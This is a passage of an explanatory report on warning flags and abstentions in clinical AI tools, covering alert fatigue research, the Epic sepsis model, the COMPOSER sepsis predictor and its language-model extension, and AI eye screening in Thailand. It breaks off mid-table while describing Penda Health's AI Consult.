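All of these rules need someone to decide how bad each kind of error is. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Birch, Creel and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't decide this for every patient. A cut-off that turns a probability into "disease" or "no disease" sets how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. But one patient may accept an invasive test to rule out a small risk of cancer, while another would rather avoid the test. If the software shows only the label, neither the patient nor the clinician can tell that the label depends on a value judgement.

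The standard theory of decisions makes the argument precise. If a patient considers missing the disease R times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above

t = 1 / (1 + R)

Suppose a model estimates a risk of 10%, and its uncertainty puts the true risk anywhere from 6% to 15%.

| Patient's view: a missed disease is... | Treatment is worthwhile above | What the uncertainty means for the decision |
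|---|---|---|
| 19 times as bad | 5% | Treat, whatever the true risk within the range |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | The decision could go either way |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | Don't treat, whatever the true risk within the range |

A warning would help the second patient, who might want another test before deciding. For the other two, it would interrupt without changing the decision. Withholding the estimate would be worse for them, because even a rough range would settle what they should do. A tool that uses one cut-off for everyone can't distinguish these patients, however well it measures its own uncertainty.

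This is harder to apply in practice. A patient with a suspected brain bleed may be unconscious, and the radiologist reading the scan usually never meets the patient. Screening programmes set one recall policy for a whole population, partly so that everyone gets the same service. Patients may also struggle to say whether a missed disease is 4 or 19 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, and clinicians may substitute their own preferences. The argument applies most strongly to decisions that leave time for a conversation, such as whether to have a biopsy or start a long-term drug. A calibrated probability with its range would serve the patient better in those cases than a label or no output.

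## How many warnings can clinicians take before they ignore them?

Researchers have not established a safe number. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that the best volume of alerts is unknown, and cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts. Few hospitals have used flags on AI outputs, so nearly all the evidence comes from older alerts, such as drug-interaction pop-ups, vaccination reminders and alarms about a patient's condition.

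### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override a medication alert when they go ahead with the order anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. But experts who checked the overrides judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For example, a doctor may rightly dismiss an interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs for years. A high override rate can therefore reflect poor alerts rather than careless clinicians.

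Clinicians may dismiss the important alerts along with the rest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. In a survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76% of physicians called alerts helpful, but 55% said they dismissed them without reading them.

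Clinicians accept some alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of the warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a decline. The warnings were rare (612 in the busiest year), and each was based on that patient's test result.

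### What makes clinicians stop responding

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, where clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, where an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. The team analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013.

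The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

If each additional reminder lowered the acceptance rate by 30%, the number of accepted reminders would peak at three per visit. A third reminder would raise the total by about 5%, but a fourth would lower it by about 7%. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. This is only a rough guide, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians with different patients and did not test what happens when the same clinician gets fewer reminders.

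The evidence on desensitization is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite a study of clinical trial recruitment alerts in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York clinicians in Ancker's study were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so some may have stopped paying attention before the new reminders arrived.

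In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors interviewed in Australia described becoming desensitised to alerts. Some recognised an alert by its title or colours and closed it without reading the rest. One compared the process to "whack-a-mole". Making an error could shock a doctor into reading alerts properly again, but the old habit was likely to return. Others were tired by alerts that took a lot of effort to interpret. With 20 volunteers, the study can't show how common each problem is. But some doctors said that an alert they closed quickly had still prompted them to think, so override counts are an incomplete measure.

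Recent reviews also suggest that clinicians ignore alerts when they get too many, but the evidence is fairly weak. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and in some hospitals staff deliberately switched alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a UK study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and had higher override rates than nurses with fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) describes research on how to reduce alert fatigue as limited.

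### Which findings carry over to AI flags

The override rates above probably don't apply to flags on AI outputs. Most medication alerts and reminders follow fixed rules, such as "warn if these two drugs appear together", so the same alert returns whenever the patient renews a prescription. A flag usually concerns a new scan or a new answer. Doctors may also find it easier to accept a warning about the software's decision than a drug alert about their own. But a drug alert identifies a specific danger, while a flag may indicate only that something could be wrong.

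The effect of false alarms is more likely to carry over. Ancker and colleagues cite research on alarms outside health records showing that people respond less as they learn that an alarm is unreliable. They also mention *probability matching*, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is right. Radiologists rarely get quick feedback, so they may take longer to learn how reliable a flag is.

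### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of alert burden from a prediction model is the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software. The model recalculates each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. Its alerts warn about patients rather than about doubtful AI outputs, but clinicians have limited attention for both.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model generated alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis it did catch, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. There were therefore about 38 hospitalizations with an alert for every patient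 whose treatment the model might have sped up.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that clinicians using the model would need to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis, even with only one alert per patient. *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) later corrected this figure to 8. If clinicians instead re-evaluated a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case. Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using imprecise billing codes.

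Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had adjusted the new version to its own patients. The table gives the range across the four systems, with thresholds set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

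| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model is clearly better, but staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one hospital's threshold may not suit another. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organizations still had the first version.

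The result also depends on how an evaluator counts alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at three Boston-area hospitals without local adjustment. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician would experience, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

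### Why a flag becomes less believable as the model improves

Sepsis alerts are mostly false largely because sepsis is rare. Flags on AI outputs have the same problem when errors are rare, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5-thinking. Suppose a flag catches 80% of a model's errors and also marks 10% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs before and after the developer improves the model.

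| | Model wrong on 5% | Model wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 10 |
| Errors flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Total flags | 135 | 107 |
| Flag precision | 30% | 7.5% |

The improvement removes four-fifths of the errors but only about a fifth of the flags, so the share of flags that mark a real error falls from almost one in three to about one in 13. The radiologist therefore has good reason to take each flag less seriously, even though the flag separates right from wrong outputs as well as before and a flagged output is still far more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one.

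The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.9% to restore the 30% precision while still catching eight errors. Without a score that is much better at detecting errors, the hospital could restore that precision only by raising the cut-off and catching fewer errors. A hospital that updates its AI model without checking the flag could therefore get a safer model but a less useful warning.

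### When a flag is worth showing

A flag is worth showing if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, B the benefit of correcting an error, and r the chance that the clinician acts on the flag and corrects it. Let C be the cost of the interruption. The benefit arises only if the output is wrong and the clinician acts, so its expected value is p × r × B. The flag is worthwhile when p × r × B > C, or

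p > C / (r × B)

For example, suppose an interruption takes 2 minutes of a radiologist's time, and the hospital would spend 60 minutes of radiologists' time to correct one error. If the radiologist acts on half of the flags, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 60), or 6.7%. Flagging an output with a 10% chance of error is worthwhile, because the expected benefit is 3 minutes. Flagging one with a 5% chance isn't, because the expected benefit of 1.5 minutes is less than the time the interruption takes.

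The hard part is choosing the numbers. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is about 5 seconds each, so it mostly reflects the time needed to close an alert. Rereading a scan takes longer, and an interruption can also cause a mistake in other work. B differs between errors, since missing a brain bleed is usually worse than reporting one that isn't there. If radiologists would have caught some errors without help, r should count only the additional corrections due to the flag.

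#### What calibration adds

The rule uses p to decide whether a flag is worth the time it takes, so p has to be calibrated. If the tool assigns a 10% chance of error to outputs that are wrong only 4% of the time, the hospital will spend 2 minutes on each of those flags for a benefit worth 1.2 minutes.

Calibration doesn't limit the number of flags, though. If a model is wrong on 8% of outputs and a perfectly calibrated tool gives every output an 8% chance of error, every output exceeds the 6.7% threshold and gets a flag. Even with a better score, a new scanner that makes the model less reliable could push hundreds of outputs over the threshold in a day. Each flag might look worthwhile if the radiologist still acted on half of them, but that is unlikely with so many.

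#### Why the threshold can't be set for each case alone

The chance that a clinician acts on a flag, r, depends on the other flags. Suppose a radiologist gets 20 flags a day, of which 6 mark real errors, and acts on half of them. Suppose also that one more flag per day lowers r from 0.50 to 0.49 (an invented figure). If the new flag has a 10% chance of being right, its expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.49 × 60, or 2.9 minutes, and it takes 2 minutes of the radiologist's time. But the radiologist also corrects slightly fewer of the other 6 errors, an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 × 60, or 3.6 minutes, so the extra flag does more harm than good.

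In general, if r falls from r₀ to r₁ and the existing flags are expected to contain S errors, the threshold for a new flag becomes

p > [C + (r₀ − r₁) × B × S] / (r₁ × B)

In the example this is 5.6 / 29.4, or 19%, nearly three times the threshold for a flag considered alone.

Probability matching, in which clinicians act on the same share of flags as are right, would make the problem worse. When 30% of flags were right, clinicians would correct 12 of the 40 flagged errors in the earlier table. After the model improved, only 7.5% of flags would be right, and clinicians would correct fewer than one of the eight flagged errors. With the same costs as before, the simple threshold would rise from 11% to 44%. Raising the cut-off would remove many false alarms, and clinicians might then trust the flags again.

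There is less evidence for that recovery than one might expect. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital switched off irrelevant alerts. But halving the number of alerts by removing ones that pharmacists always dismissed would produce the same drop, even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to the rest. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change prescribing. This suggests that the removed alerts had been doing little good, but not that doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

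### Designs that limit interruptions

Hospitals can also make each flag less burdensome, or choose more carefully who sees it and when. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes several methods for medication alerts as feasible in single-site studies. One of them, software that learns which alerts a prescriber tends to ignore, could hide warnings that the prescriber is wrong to ignore.

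#### Passive display and graded levels

A passive flag, such as a coloured mark beside the AI's output, doesn't interrupt anyone, which lowers C but can also lower r. Most of the alerts that Australian doctors failed to notice in Newton and colleagues' study were passive. If a mark takes only 6 seconds of attention but the radiologist acts on just 5% of marks, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.05 × 60), or 3.3%. The hospital could justify flagging more outputs with marks than with pop-ups, but radiologists would correct only a tenth as many of the errors in any given set of flagged outputs.

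Another option is to show warnings only on request. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) describes a system in which doctors press a button to see certain medication alerts. This avoids pop-ups, but many of the alerts were still irrelevant to the patient, which could discourage doctors from pressing the button. On-request warnings are also a poor fit for AI errors, because a doctor who trusts a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask for a warning.

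Grading warnings by severity lets a system interrupt clinicians only for the most serious cases. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

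The differences are large, but the display can't explain all of them because each level covered different kinds of mistake. An intercepted prescription also isn't proof that the doctor agreed with the alert. The reminders had so little effect that the hospital could probably have dropped most of them.

Grading also fails if the top level fills up with false alarms. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. About half of those alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. The level of an AI flag should depend on both the chance of an error and the harm an error could do. A rule that stops a radiologist from signing a flagged report would be hard to defend if only 30% of the flags were right. The next section covers an example of grading in patient care,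 the traffic-light display at Penda Health.

#### A fixed budget of flags

A hospital could decide in advance how many flags it will show per shift. If it showed them as they arose until it reached the limit, early false alarms could use up the allowance before a serious error appeared. Research on muting sepsis alerts suggests that this is a real risk. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think false alerts early in a patient's stay silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. In the 2026 validation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

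A better method would spend the budget on the most valuable flags:

1. Choose an average number of flags per shift.
2. Rank recent outputs by the chance of error multiplied by the benefit of correcting it.
3. Find the cut-off that would have produced the chosen number of flags.
4. Apply that cut-off to new outputs as they arrive, even if one shift goes over budget.
5. If the number of flags suddenly jumps, have the team responsible for the AI model investigate.

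The last step matters because a strict limit would hide a surge in errors. If a software update breaks the model, the hospital should probably switch it off instead of showing radiologists the worst few errors each day.

In the earlier example, 40 of the 135 flags were right. If the hospital keeps only the top 50 flags and 25 of them are right, flag sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, but precision rises from 30% to 50%. If clinicians act on a share of flags equal to the precision, they would correct about 12 errors in both cases, with 85 fewer interruptions under the limit. If they would have acted on most of the 135 flags, the limit would leave many more errors uncorrected. So a hospital needs to measure how its clinicians respond to flags before it chooses how many to show.

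#### Grouping flags and choosing who gets them

Grouping warnings reduces interruptions without removing information. Newton and colleagues quote a doctor who wanted one alert saying that all of a patient's blood results were back. A note-writing assistant could list every doubtful claim in one box just before the doctor signs the note. But doctors may dismiss a long list of weak warnings all at once. Urgent warnings, such as one about a suspected missed bleed, also can't be held until the end of a shift.

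Removing repeated warnings is a simpler step. In Ancker and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once had a 99.9% chance of overriding it the next time. A tool that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes should therefore repeat a flag only if the output or the reason for doubting it has changed.

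Sometimes another person is better placed to check a warning. In the study of "very severe" interactions, pharmacists reviewed overridden alerts and advised the prescriber in 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted 79% of this advice, or about 25 recommendations per 1,000 overrides reviewed. The pharmacists' messages were much more credible than the raw alerts, but pharmacists also had to review the 968 overrides per 1,000 that led to no advice. For AI imaging, a radiographer could handle flags about a badly positioned scan, but a radiologist would still need to check flags about a possible missed bleed.

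Clinicians also differ in how often they act on warnings. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) cites some researchers who recommend letting clinics and individual users adjust an AI tool's threshold. The formula supports a higher threshold for clinicians who rarely act on flags, but they may need warnings most.

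#### Limits shared across several AI tools

A hospital may buy AI tools from several vendors, each of which sets a threshold that looks reasonable for its own product. If ten tools each show a clinician five flags a day, the clinician sees 50. A vendor loses nothing when its flags make the clinician less responsive to other vendors' tools. The hospital could limit the total number of flags and rank those from all the tools by expected benefit. This would require calibrated probabilities from every vendor and a common scale for harm, so that the software could compare a doubtful head-CT reading with a doubtful drug dose.

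One kind of alert may reduce attention to another, but the evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians inappropriately overrode more interaction alerts when less important ones appeared at the same time. But in their own data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. They suspect this is because those clinicians' patients took many medicines and had complex conditions, not because extra alerts helped. A hospital could test for the effect by switching on one tool's flags in some departments before others and measuring whether clinicians there respond less to flags from their existing tools.

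## What has happened when such flags were used in patient care?

The sepsis model COMPOSER gives no risk estimate when a patient's data differ too much from the examples it learned from. Two emergency departments in San Diego began using it in December 2022. In Thailand, eye-screening software rejected poor-quality photographs, and nurses had to deal with the consequences. At clinics in Nairobi, a language model warned clinicians about their own possible mistakes, not the AI's. None of these projects compared the same AI with and without a warning about its own errors, so they provide more evidence about how warnings and abstentions fit into daily work than about whether flags improve care.

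### How COMPOSER decides that a case is indeterminate

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts early. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed COMPOSER to predict it from vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. Every hour, the software does the following:

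1. It gives each measurement a weight that shrinks as the measurement gets older.
2. It condenses the weighted measurements into a short list of numbers.
3. It compares that list with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
4. If the patient matches neither collection, it labels the case indeterminate. Otherwise, it estimates the risk of sepsis.

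The weight in the first step is

weight = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24))]

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns for each type of measurement. With an α of 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a three-day-old result about 0.09. This lets the model discount old results without learning from how often staff order tests, a habit that differs between hospitals.

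The comparison in the third step is a form of conformal prediction. The software measures how similar the new patient is to the stored examples, and how similar each stored example is to the rest. It then calculates

p = (stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient) / (all stored examples)

Suppose each collection holds 200 examples. If 6 of the septic examples are as unusual as the new patient, p is 0.03, which is below the cut-off of 0.05, so the patient doesn't match the septic collection. If 40 of the non-septic examples are as unusual, p is 0.20, so the patient matches the non-septic collection, and one match is enough for a prediction.

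Although the cut-off was 0.05, far more than 5% of ordinary cases were indeterminate, because the stored examples were not a random sample of patients. The researchers selected the examples by how much data was missing and how far the model's prediction was from the truth, using the limits that worked best for detecting sepsis. A case can therefore be indeterminate because of an unusual illness, a data error or too few test results.

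### What the label did on past patients

The researchers tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego and Emory University Hospital, including those used for training. Across more than 6 million hourly predictions, it labelled as indeterminate about 20% of predictions for non-septic patients and about 8% for septic patients. The lower rate for septic patients matters because an indeterminate prediction produces no alert. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients had every prediction in the period around sepsis labelled indeterminate.

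At Emory, which had supplied no training data, the team compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network.

| | Intensive care: plain network | Intensive care: COMPOSER | Emergency: plain network | Emergency: COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 29.6 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 3.8 |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

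False alarms fell by 86% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department, but the share of correct alarms barely changed. These results are hard to reconcile. Sepsis was present in about 3% of the hourly intensive-care records. If both models caught about 80% of those, the rise in specificity should have roughly tripled the share of correct alarms. The researchers may have counted the measures differently. If the share did stay the same, correct alarms must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones.

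Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with the reduction, but the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. A fairer test of the label would have compared COMPOSER with and without step 4.

How COMPOSER compared with Epic's sepsis model, which UC San Diego was already using, depended on the department. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, where the hospital later deployed it, the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 4.7 and 5 per 100 patient-hours, and a larger share of Epic's alarms was correct (36% compared with 21%). But COMPOSER's alarms there came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

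#### What should a nurse do with "indeterminate"?

The developers admit that "it is not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. Of the two, only a low score gives a nurse some reason to worry less, but the nurse can't tell them apart if the screen shows no alert for either.

They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the risk score the model would have given and by how much data is missing. For example, a patient with a high score and few test results might need more blood tests. They also propose tracking the weekly share of indeterminate cases, which requires nothing from the nurse, so that the team can check or retrain the model if the share suddenly rises.

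### The deployment at UC San Diego

COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022, after a silent trial in which physicians reviewed the alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before that date with 1,152 from the five months after it.

The alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose risk was above the threshold, and it listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already in progress, or that a doctor would be notified immediately. Each answer stopped further alerts for 8 or 12 hours. The alert did not appear for patients whose sepsis treatment had already begun.

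This produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% unanswered and chose to notify a doctor in response to more than half. Their responses stayed steady over the five months. This is encouraging compared with the override rates of 46% to 96% for medication alerts. But nurses who clicked an answer may not have acted on it, and with fewer than two alerts a month each, they had little opportunity to tire of them.

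#### Did fewer patients die?

The headline result is that deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points below the expected rate.

| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who got the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The expected rate comes from a statistical model that projected earlier trends forward and adjusted for the season, patients' age and illness, and how busy the departments were. Adjusting is reasonable in principle because the five months included a winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. But the actual rate fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance with this number of patients. The rest of the 1.9 points, more than half, comes from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen.

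The estimated benefit also looks large for so few alerts. At 235 a month, there were about 1,100 over the whole period. If a fifth were correct, as in the earlier tests, they flagged about 225 patients with sepsis. At the expected rate, about 26 of those patients would have died. The study's estimate amounts to 22 lives saved, so the alerts would have had to prevent most of those deaths. The alerts may have been more accurate in practice, or the patients they flagged may have been sicker than average. Otherwise, much of the estimated benefit probably came from something other than the alerts. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

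Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. The study had no comparison group from the same months because both departments switched the tool on at the same time. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Patients did get antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. The alerts may have sped up treatment, but nurses were probably more likely to notify a doctor about patients who looked seriously ill, and doctors would have treated those patients quickly anyway.

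#### Why the result says little about the label

Even if COMPOSER saved lives, this study can't show that the indeterminate label helped, because every patient after the start date had the complete system and nobody used a version that made predictions for every case. The article describes the label as preventing some alerts, but it mentions no message to nurses about indeterminate cases and doesn't report how many there were during the deployment.

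Several other design choices reduced the number of alerts, including pausing them for long periods after each answer and excluding patients already in treatment. A randomised trial of the same model with and without the label could isolate the label's effect, provided the trial also recorded any sepsis among patients whose alerts the label suppressed.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

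For a newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, the developers gave some doubtful cases to a second system instead of a nurse. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe a rule based on COMPOSER's risk score, which runs from 0 to 1:

- At 0.75 or above, the software issues an alert immediately.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model reads the doctors' notes and any scan reports before the software decides.
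- Below 0.5, there is no alert.

The doubtful cases here are those near the threshold, where most alarms had been false. They differ from the indeterminate cases, which COMPOSER still rejects separately.

The open language model, Mixtral 8x7B, answers only narrow questions, such as whether the notes mention fever or low blood pressure. The software asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. A calculator, not the language model, then ranks 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. It multiplies how common each condition is by how often that condition causes each sign in the notes. For example, suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common. If 80% of patients with sepsis have a fever and 60% have low blood pressure, compared with 10% and 30% of those with heart failure, a patient with both signs is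 16 times as likely to have sepsis as heart failure (0.48 / 0.03). This calculation treats the signs as independent, so it gives too much weight to signs that usually occur together.

The software issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes. In the retrospective test, the version with the calculator caught 72% of sepsis cases. The system caught 34% when the researchers instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis.

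The system then ran on live data from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. All of these patients had a COMPOSER score above 0.5 at some point, and 139 had sepsis.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who had an alert | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.86 |

By these figures, the language model removed about three-quarters of the false alarms without missing more sepsis, and it had to run only about ten times a day. If the result holds up, this approach is a promising way to use uncertainty, because the extra checking takes computer time instead of a clinician's attention.

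But the scoring rule probably makes the new version look better than it is. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis came first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the nurse would have received a false alarm that the study didn't count.

The system also needs a clinical note or scan report before it can make a prediction, which may delay the alert. If the note already says that the doctor suspects an infection, the alert may add little. Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. An alert might have helped these patients, unless their doctors were already acting on the suspicion.

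This was a silent trial, so it couldn't show any effect on treatment or survival.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Abstentions caused a good deal of extra work for nurses in the Thai eye-screening project, though COMPOSER's apparently caused none. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's software to look for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

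Before they had the software, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the software could give a result in under ten minutes. The developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

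Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph to get it accepted. They were especially frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the referral was pointless.

From the developers' point of view, the threshold was a sensible precaution, since software that assesses blurred images could miss disease. But clinics referred patients with rejected photographs to specialists, which could have worsened the shortage of specialists that the tool was meant to relieve. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes and aimed to screen 60% of them each year. If a fifth of those screened needed an appointment because of a rejected photograph,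 that would be 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for each specialist.

Beede and colleagues describe this as a tension between the image quality the model requires and the quality that clinics with limited resources can produce. Google's team planned to work with local staff on alternatives, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. Clinics could also send rejected images to a remote specialist, as they did under the old system. Patients would wait longer for a result, but would need to travel only if the specialist couldn't read the image either.

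Poor images also occur outside Thailand. MDedge quotes a retina specialist discussing a similar programme in Temple University's primary care clinics. She called the problem "fixable" and said that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training to avoid ungradable images.

A later study of the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients and measured the software's accuracy at 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that total combines eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many referrals happened because the software abstained. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, describes the software as robust but says important questions about its effect on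 care remain open.

### AI Consult: warnings about the clinician's decisions

Penda Health, a primary care network in Nairobi, has published much more detail on designing warnings that staff will act on. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit and point out possible errors in history-taking, tests, diagnosis or treatment. AI Consult checks the clinician's work rather than GPT-4o's own answers, so it isn't a flag in the sense used here.

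An earlier version of the software gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the new version at 15 clinics by randomly giving half the clinicians at each clinic access to it. They report 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. For the clinicians without access, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given.

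AI Consult has three colour levels. Independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing which group each visit came from. The last two columns show how often these physicians found an error in a part of the visit, for each final colour the tool gave that part.

| Level | What the clinician sees | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | 21% | 34% |
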